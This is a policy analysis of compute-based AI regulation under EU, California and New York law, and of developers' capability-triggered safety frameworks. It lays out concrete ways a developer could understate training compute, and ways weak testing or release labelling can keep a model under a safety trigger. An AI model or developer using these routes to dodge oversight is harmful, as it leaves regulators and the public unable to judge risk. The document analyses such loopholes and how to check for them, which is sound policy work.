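The United States briefly had a national threshold. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report their security measures and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states have since written their own rules.

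California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it counts later retraining as well as the original run. The law covers a developer as soon as the developer starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers above the compute threshold still have to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

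Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to the Californian law. The main remaining differences are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days, and that New York sets higher penalties for repeat violations.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
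| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has adopted a similar framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of the Californian law for the Carnegie Endowment. The Illinois law explicitly includes developing a model among the activities that bring a company within its scope, according to 虎嗅网. The main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a developer deploys a model, but the laws cover earlier stages indirectly, through internal-use risk assessments and annual outside audits.

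The penalties in California and New York are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the EU rules. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would damage a company's reputation. But a $1 million fine would not deter a company that expected to save $5 million by staying outside the law, even if it were certain to be caught.

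California prohibits developers above the compute threshold from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A false compute figure does not clearly break these rules, because it is not in itself a statement about risk. The case against the developer would be stronger if it also wrote that its model was "too small to be dangerous". New York's attorney general can also sue over false statements and missing reports.

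SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute totals, so a company that wants to stay outside the law can act as if its model were below 10^26 operations until someone proves otherwise, without having to invent a figure. Ziosi describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to verify what they claim. The state has little to verify if a company has never identified itself as covered. Ziosi writes that California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover.

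### Which developers have a motive

A developer far above a threshold gains nothing by taking a little off its figure. To get from a true total of C to a threshold of T, it has to leave out a share of

1 − T/C.

A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model would have to hide 9% of its compute to get down to the EU threshold of 10^25. It would have to hide half at 2 × 10^25 and 90% at 10^26. A disagreement over what to include might plausibly explain a 9% gap. Only an extreme way of counting or a lie could explain a 90% gap, and few people would believe the reported figure, since a leading lab's chip purchases and product launches suggest the scale of its training.

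Most developers near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP are lesser-known companies. Using optimistic 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run this size costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. They also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the same runs probably cost less than half as much by late 2026. Start-ups, and large companies for which AI is a sideline, can therefore afford to cross the EU threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

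Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up has a turnover of €50 million, that the Article 55 duties would cost it €3 million, and that it has a 10% chance of being caught if it understates its training compute. The maximum fine is €15 million, so the expected fine is at most €1.5 million, and the start-up would save at least €1.5 million on balance. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face an expected fine of up to €60 million for the same €3 million saving. The percentage limit therefore deters large companies, which rarely need to understate their compute, much more than it deters small companies near the threshold. The start-up could still lose more than the fine, because investors might leave or the Commission might take its model off the market.

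Hiding the total may also help a developer only briefly. Heim and Koessler cite research that found the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A developer whose training runs grew at that rate would go from 1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks, and its next major model would be far over the threshold. It would then need the safety staff and procedures it had avoided, and it would have a false statement on its record. Understating makes more sense for a company that intends to keep making models of about the same size.

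Large labs also have models near the threshold, because they sell small versions alongside their flagships. The EU duties apply to each model separately, so a lab could in principle save work by keeping a small model outside them. It would probably save less than a start-up, since it already has testers, security and incident procedures for its larger models.

California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts many of those that would otherwise have the strongest motive to understate their compute. A start-up that has raised enough money for a 10^26 FLOP training run but earns $50 million a year avoids these duties whatever compute figure it reports. Probably only a few companies have much to gain from understating compute, namely those with revenue above the limit and a largest model only slightly above 10^26 FLOP,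 such as a software or telecoms group with a modest AI division. Companies could also try to keep their revenue under the limit, but investors reward high revenue, and auditors check it.

Companies that dislike a threshold can also lobby to change it. In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the EU threshold and ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a new figure. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the incentive to understate compute for most of the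 companies now near 10^25, but create one for a smaller group with larger budgets.

### Whether compute thresholds reward the wrong thing

In 2024, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a law based on compute encourages developers to use less of it. Most companies want to grow, so a bank must give up something it values to escape a rule based on its size. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that developers already want to reduce. Thresholds therefore "swim against the current of AI development", in Ball's words, and strengthen the existing incentive to use less compute.

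Ball's evidence was how quickly developers were finding more efficient methods. The AI company Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with about one-eighteenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had combined existing open models into a better one with very little additional compute. Ball concluded that lawmakers would have two poor options. They could keep raising the threshold and regulate only the largest companies, while others soon reached the same capabilities with less compute, or they could leave it alone and eventually cover much of the industry. Ball preferred technical standards and existing law, though he accepted that reporting requirements at the frontier might be of some use.

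Heim and Koessler agree that better methods weaken the link between compute and risk. Their argument that thresholds are hard to dodge applies only while the training method stays the same, and they see better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion. On this view, developers would look for better methods even without a law, so the threshold has little effect on research and mainly needs updating. But a developer just above the threshold has an additional reason to immediately apply a known way of reducing training compute, which may give it an equally capable model that the law no longer covers.

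Defenders of thresholds mainly argue that they are only used to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler compare them with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a regulator without such a filter would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

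This defence fits a simple reporting rule better than it fits the AI Act. A European provider that crosses the threshold has to test its model, secure it and manage its risks, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong. Those duties cost money even if the tests find nothing alarming. A company gains more by staying below a threshold when crossing it triggers heavier duties. Heim and Koessler recognise this tension and recommend that cruder measures of risk trigger less costly requirements.

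Transformer also calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a company would secretly train a frontier model, because few would spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to a government that would probably find out. This argument is convincing for the largest runs but much weaker for a run costing a few million dollars, which is enough to reach the EU threshold. It also does not cover a company that trains a model openly but counts part of the compute differently.

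A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer when it is used, which takes more compute but adds nothing to its training total. Transformer acknowledges that such models could slip under a threshold. It suggests counting other forms of compute too, or covering any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold. The EU's designation power already works somewhat like the second option. Under that kind of rule, the developer of a small but capable model has less to gain from a low compute figure and more to gain from low test scores.

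## How training compute is counted, and how a lower total can result

To calculate its training compute, a developer has to decide which of its computing jobs belong in the total and then estimate how many operations they took. Either step can determine whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both steps. The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, though they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

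### Two formulas

The first formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute, in FLOP, can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of one chip, and the average share of that speed the chips reached, called utilization. Suppose a lab runs 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, for 70 days. At 40% utilization, the run used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 45%, it used 1.08 × 10^25 and crossed the EU threshold of 10^25. The lab knows the number of chips and the running time from its records, so an error or a convenient assumption is most likely to be in the utilization figure.

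A developer can also get H wrong. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a lab trains with 8-bit numbers and measures U against the 8-bit peak, but enters the 16-bit peak as H, its reported total will be about half the correct figure.

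Many labs also save memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. The guidelines let developers leave out this recomputation. A chip's own counters include it, so a developer that relies on those counters has to estimate the recomputation and subtract it. Outsiders would find that estimate hard to check.

The second formula starts from the model and its data:

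C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model trains on, including repeats. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer that entered only the 61 billion would get a total that is too low by a factor of 164.

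This shortcut works for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, multiplying by all 600 billion gives a total 15 times too high. The developer can therefore honestly report far less compute than the model's size suggests.

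The two methods of counting training compute should roughly agree. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, a draft opened for comment in April 2025, applied both to a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The estimate based on the model's size and data was 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP, and the estimate based on chip hours was 2.1 × 10^22, about 6% more. A developer may choose either method, and a gap of that size matters only when the total is close to a threshold.

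### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The European Commission expects developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions.

| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Training a larger parent model for distillation |
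| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose weights they merge or start from | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Recomputation to save memory |

The Commission counts the compute used for discarded samples of synthetic (artificially generated) data because the developer needed them to find the good ones. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the internet.

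The exemption for experiments covers compute that improves the model only through what people learn from it. This can be a large amount, since final training runs account for a minority of research spending at the companies that Denain and Wu examined. A reward model, which grades another model's answers during training, affects capabilities more directly. Researchers at Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind point out in Epoch's newsletter that labs may generate millions of responses to build one. They also note that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A lab could shift some effort into such models without raising the total it has to report.

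Merging is less useful for lowering the reported total. A lab that starts from the weights of an 8 × 10^24 FLOP model and trains them with another 3 × 10^24 should report 1.1 × 10^25, so splitting the work into two stages doesn't reduce the total. But according to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

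The guidelines also define "training compute" more narrowly for general-purpose models without systemic risk, as only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. This excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer must still use the cumulative total to determine whether its model crosses the systemic-risk threshold. A lab could therefore have two correct figures for one model, and a careless reader might compare the smaller one with the 10^25 threshold.

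Reinforcement learning makes the difference larger. The model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, so it must first generate a lot of text. If D includes only the tokens that the model learned from, 6 × P × D leaves out the compute used to generate the others. The general rule appears to include that compute, since the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities.

Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that refinement after pre-training usually added about 1% to the compute used. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. At that ratio, a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have a total of 1.08 × 10^25. They also wrote that compute for reasoning training had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months.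 A lab that reports only its pre-training compute now leaves out much more than it would have in 2023.

### One model on both sides of the threshold

Consider a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The main run uses

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 10% below the EU threshold. But 2 trillion of the tokens are private synthetic data. To get them, the lab used another model of the same size to generate 8 trillion tokens and discarded three-quarters. Generating text takes only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter for each token, so this added

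2 × (1 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.06 × 10^25, so the lab has to notify the Commission. If it counted only the 2 trillion tokens it kept, it would add 0.4 × 10^24 and get 9.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

| What the lab counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Main run and the synthetic tokens it kept | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
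| Main run and all the synthetic tokens it generated | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

An engineer could make this mistake honestly. The training logs record the 2 trillion tokens that went into the model, but the other 6 trillion may appear only in another team's records. A company that buys synthetic data may not know how much the supplier discarded. The AI Office recognised this problem in its draft and proposed accepting reasonable estimates if developers documented how they made them.

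Synthetic data in this example adds 18% to the main run's compute, which is high but possible. Epoch AI and its co-authors report that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training budget, and they call this a relatively extreme case.

The lab also has lawful ways to get below the threshold. It could generate the data with a 10-billion-parameter model, which would cut the extra compute to 1.6 × 10^23 and the total to about 9.2 × 10^24. The lab would actually use less compute, though the data might be worse. Or it could publish the 2 trillion tokens and argue that the exemption for public data now applies. The model would be the same, but the lab would be giving its rivals data that cost a lot to make. The guidelines do not specify whether data that a developer publishes itself qualifies, or whether the compute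 used to generate the discarded samples would also be exempt.

### The distillation exclusion

The largest reduction can come from leaving out the compute used to train the "teacher" in distillation, the larger model that helps train a smaller "student". DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI and its co-authors. Meta trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth.

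The Commission changed, or at least clarified, its position on teacher models between the draft guidelines and the final text. Casper and colleagues read the AI Office's draft as counting the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. The draft's section on counting did not mention teachers, but it included activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", which could cover training a teacher. The final guidelines expressly let developers leave that compute out.

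A lab might train a 400-billion-parameter teacher model on 15 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and then train a 50-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the final guidelines, the lab can ignore the teacher's compute when counting the student's, although the teacher took 12 times as much.

The exclusion may be narrower than it looks, because it covers only the parent's training. The teacher also has to process the student's data, and on a plain reading of the general rule, this compute counts because it contributes to the student's capabilities. If the teacher processes all 10 trillion tokens, its forward passes add 8 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the student's total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the lab uses the teacher for only the last 2 trillion tokens, they add 1.6 × 10^24 and the total is 4.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. A lab that wanted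 a low figure could leave out the teacher's forward passes and claim that the exclusion covered them.

There are good reasons for leaving out the teacher's training compute. A developer that learns from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute that model took. Counting the teacher in full would also put every student of a frontier model above the threshold, even very small and weak ones. If the teacher is on sale in Europe, its developer already has to comply with the rules for it. The exclusion matters most when the teacher stays in-house, because the rules may then not cover the teacher, while the student can gain much of its ability with little counted compute.

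A low total that results from distillation is weak evidence of a developer's motive. Developers distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, and they would do so even if there were no threshold. They can also tell the public whether a larger model was involved, even if the law does not require it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", according to Epoch AI.

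### What the 30% margin allows

Developers may estimate training compute by any method if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission explains that precise totals can be hard to get, especially before training ends. Developers must also document their method, their assumptions and how uncertain these are.

If a developer reports R, the report meets the standard as long as the true total is between 0.7R and 1.3R. A report of exactly 10^25 FLOP, which is not above the threshold, would therefore be accurate enough even if the true total were 1.3 × 10^25. This means a report can be up to 23% below the true total, since 1 − 1/1.3 is about 0.23. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could not report a total at or below the threshold and still meet the standard.

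In the synthetic data example, the true total was 1.06 × 10^25 and the faulty count was 9.4 × 10^24. The difference is well within the margin, but the count is still wrong because the lab left out compute that it should have included. The margin is for uncertainty about the size of the total.

The "best judgement" condition stops a developer from deliberately picking the low end of its estimate. Suppose its engineers think a run used between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, most likely 1.05 × 10^25. Their best judgement is that the model is above the threshold. If the company reports 8.5 × 10^24, it is giving a number its own staff consider unlikely. A company with complete logs has even less excuse for reporting a low figure, since it hardly needs to estimate.

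A developer that knows it has crossed the Act's threshold of 10^25 has to notify the Commission, even if the margin might let it report a lower figure. A lawyer could dispute this, because the condition, read literally, requires only that the developer believe its figure is accurate within 30%, and 8.5 × 10^24 would pass that test if the true total were 1.05 × 10^25. But the margin exists to help developers that cannot measure precisely, and the guidelines cannot raise the Act's threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

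Choosing between methods is harder to police. A lab may estimate 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP from the model's size and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware, then submit the lower figure. If it has no reason to trust one method more, either figure is defensible. But a lab that always submits the lower estimate will understate its compute on average. With two independent estimates that each have a typical error of 10%, the lower one falls short by about 6% on average. An honest lab would choose its method before seeing the results, or report both figures.

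The margin probably helps a dishonest developer most by making an offence harder to prove. If EU officials find that a model reported at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP used 1.2 × 10^25, they also need to show that the developer knew the reported figure was too low. The developer's other documents could provide evidence of this. A lab that assumed 35% chip utilisation in its report to officials and 45% in its budget for the same run would have trouble defending the 35% figure as its best judgement.

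### Narrower and wider rules

Developers had proposed their own rules before the Commission published its guidelines. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by several leading AI companies, recommends counting all operations equally and leaving out recomputation and discarded versions of a model. Under the brief's approach, a developer that combines several models and trains the result further should count the compute of all of them, but should count models separately if they merely work together, such as a chatbot and a safety filter.

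The Commission's final rules resemble these in several ways. The main difference is that the brief does not mention synthetic data or distillation. A developer that followed the brief could report the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP main run in the example and reasonably believe that it had met the industry standard. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each model in a fixed period, such as six months. That would reduce paperwork, but the developer would partly decide which variant counts as the best.

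The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was stricter about precision than the Commission, though. It would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, the same figure as in the AI Office's draft. The 5% limit applies to shortcuts such as ignoring minor parts of the model, while the Commission's 30% margin covers all uncertainty, including forecasts made before training ends. Still, a developer that can measure its compute to within 5% has little need for a 30% margin.

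Casper and colleagues would count much more than the Forum, including the teacher's training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that proposes hard limits on training compute, does the same and also counts the work of preparing data for fine-tuning. For the 50-billion-parameter student above, such a rule gives 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP if the teacher processed all the data. The Commission's final rules give 1.1 × 10^25, and a count of the student's run alone gives 3 × 10^24. The highest figure is almost 16 times the lowest, without any false reporting.

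A wider rule leaves developers fewer ways to move compute out of the total, but it makes the total harder to calculate and check. It can also count the same compute repeatedly. If one teacher model has ten students, the compute used to train the teacher is counted ten times. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise. Developers would count everything that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, unless they can show that it meets clear criteria for exclusion. But the researchers admit that companies share so little about their methods that much of the guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

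Even the broadest rule for counting training compute leaves out capability gains that need no extra training, such as those from tools. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could avoid the duties that apply above a threshold by using techniques that reduce training compute.

### Checking a reported total

Erben and colleagues distinguish a regulator's task of checking the compute a developer declares from its task of making sure there were no undeclared runs. For the first task, they suggest comparing the results of the two formulas. A developer that lowered its figure by understating D, the number of tokens, would also have to change its records of chips and running time, or the results would no longer match.

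This check works well against a false number but less well against an omission. If a lab leaves out the compute it used to generate synthetic data, both formulas can still agree on the main run. To find the missing compute, officials would need to see what else the lab's chips were doing. Erben and colleagues therefore also discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

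Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. A company that had never calculated its total training compute would find it hard to claim that not knowing the figure was an honest error.

### Looking for bunching among AI models

If models are bunching just below 10^25 FLOP, outsiders cannot yet see it in official data. Only developers of models above the threshold have to notify the Commission, which must protect their trade secrets. Fewer developers now publish their training compute, so researchers mostly have to rely on estimates.

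Epoch AI's list, the most useful for this purpose, names 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 22 are probably below that threshold, but Epoch cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. The list was unchanged in November 2026, and its newest entries, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, date from mid-2025, so it provides almost no evidence of how developers have behaved since the EU duties began to apply in August 2025.

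Epoch estimated training compute in three ways. Where developers had published a model's size and data, or details of their hardware, it used calculations like the Commission's two formulas. Where they hadn't, it often inferred compute from test scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knew. For the remaining models, it made an informed guess from the company's resources and the quality of the product. It rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and 8 of the models have no numerical estimate.

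Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 6 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. They include Inflection-2, whose developer announced its compute, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The list was not meant to cover models below the threshold, so it can't show whether models bunch just under it. Many of the models also came out well before the duties applied, when their developers had less reason to care which side of the threshold they were on.

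A few models are known to fall below the threshold. Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 FLOP for Movie Gen, its video model, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold may have influenced either figure, or the project may simply have needed that much compute. One model's total isn't enough to tell which, just as having 49 employees doesn't prove that a French firm is avoiding a works council.

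The errors in the estimates are a more serious problem. When Epoch tested its method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates from test scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the threshold, although the model's actual compute was below it. For Llama 3 70B, which used 6.3 × 10^24, it gave 2.0 × 10^25. A critic who relied on these estimates could have accused both developers of hiding compute when their published figures were correct.

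Errors of this size would hide a cluster of models just below the threshold. If 20 developers each trained a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, typical estimates would range from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, and a chart would show a broad hump instead of a spike. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 12 have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold, so an average error could have put them on the wrong side of it. Fewer than 12 are actually doubtful, because Epoch calculated some of these estimates from published details.

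Epoch AI's estimates also differ from the legal total because they count the compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data. Epoch would put the model in the worked example at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while the Commission's rules give 1.06 × 10^25. A spike just below 10^25 in Epoch's data could therefore include models that are legally above the threshold and whose developers have notified the Commission.

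Even if the compute figures were perfect, there would be too few models to support a firm conclusion. If four models would normally fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in a given period, and the threshold doubled this to eight, researchers would have only weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in twenty.

More data will become available as more models cross the compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Data will stay scarce for longer at the higher American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

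Kumar and Manning also point out that rules may discourage developers from releasing regulated models. This would leave a gap just above the threshold in a list of public models, even if no one had trained a smaller model or reported a false number. The gap would look much like bunching, so researchers would need to know about unreleased models to tell the difference.

A better test would compare two records of the same models, as the French researchers did. The AI Office could compare developers' reported totals with its own estimates from chip records, and see whether the reported totals fall short more often near 10^25 than near, for example, 3 × 10^24, where no duty begins. Outsiders cannot make this comparison using test scores. If developers understated their compute by 20% on average, and outside estimates had errors as large as Epoch's but no general bias, it would take roughly 80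 models to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. Where outsiders calculate compute from a developer's published model size and data, more models would not help, because a false figure would put the same error into their estimate.

The published data could not show modest bunching near the threshold, so the lack of visible bunching is very weak evidence that developers ignore it. The data also cannot support an accusation against any particular developer near the threshold.

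## Capability triggers in developers' own safety frameworks

Leading AI developers have also set thresholds for themselves, based on what a model can do rather than the compute used to train it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it will add when a model has them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A developer can calculate compute with a formula, but it has to judge whether a model is dangerous. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has more ways to conclude that a model is below the threshold without writing anything false.

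### From trigger to safeguard

Each framework sets capability triggers, which are descriptions of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The developer tests its models, decides whether any has reached a trigger, and if so adds the safeguards. That can mean delaying a release, or even training, until they are ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has reduced the risk enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

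Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability triggers: the ability to help with known chemical or biological weapons, to help with novel ones, to carry out sabotage in important settings, and to automate research. For each, Anthropic describes what it will do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. Its staff assess the risks in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

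The main triggers in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are Critical Capability Levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a written safety case before the company releases a model widely. Since April 2026 the framework has also had Tracked Capability Levels. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment before a model becomes critical. An intermediate level spreads the burden of a finding of high capability over two steps, so the company gains less by rating a model just below the upper level.

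All three companies write their own triggers, run the tests and interpret the results. A company can conclude that a model is below a trigger by leaving the model out of testing, testing it weakly, treating uncertainty as evidence of low capability, or wording the trigger so that the model doesn't meet it. It can also do any of these for honest reasons.

### Models with late or missing reports

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it wrote in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, although it was the company's largest. It explained that several earlier models did better on most of its tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI later removed that label from the card. The label hid little, because the company had tested the model and published results.

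The same label had a larger effect in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model did not need a separate one because it was not a frontier model. A month later, OpenAI added that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model it had already tested, and that users could not interact with GPT-4.1 in any new ways.

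This argument is reasonable because a weaker model will usually stay below any trigger that a stronger one has not reached. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one task. GPT-4.1 was particularly good at programming, which is close to the skills OpenAI tests under cybersecurity. Without a system card, outsiders had to take the company's word that nothing important had changed.

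Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said that the first release was experimental, that it published cards when models became generally available, and that it had tested the model for safety. But the public could already use the model, and calling the release experimental did not change the risks to users. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, though not the Critical Capability Level.

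These three cases show that a developer can delay or avoid publishing a finding by deciding which releases count under its safety framework. None of them shows that a company knew of a dangerous ability and hid it.

Developers have even more discretion over models they keep in-house. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. It scored about 1.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, with wide error bars. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points to a larger difference on a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A reader who saw only the index would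 think the two models were closer than the research test suggests.

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier models in sabotage or automated research. The report must always cover a model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For other internal models, the company may have to decide before it finishes testing whether the risks are great enough to report, though it did report an internal model, Model 2.

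### How hard the testers try

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and admitted that some of its tests had not used basic elicitation techniques. One was "best-of-N", in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best answer. Another was chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step before it answers.

Leaving out such a technique can change a finding. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is

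1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

If the developer regards a 50% success rate as dangerous, the model is far below the trigger with one attempt and above it with ten. The ten-attempt success rate predicts risk better when an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, as with a program that breaks into a computer. It is less relevant to a biological experiment, where each attempt may take weeks.

Anthropic judged it unlikely to have missed much and began tracking such gaps. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. To avoid rushed work, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The longer interval can produce better tests, but a model may improve for longer before anyone checks it again.

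The same revision replaced a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation with a requirement that Anthropic match the effort it expected from potential attackers. The new requirement is closer to what determines the risk, since attackers are not limited to 1%. But an auditor could have checked the old rule against the company's records, while reasonable people can disagree about how hard an attacker would try.

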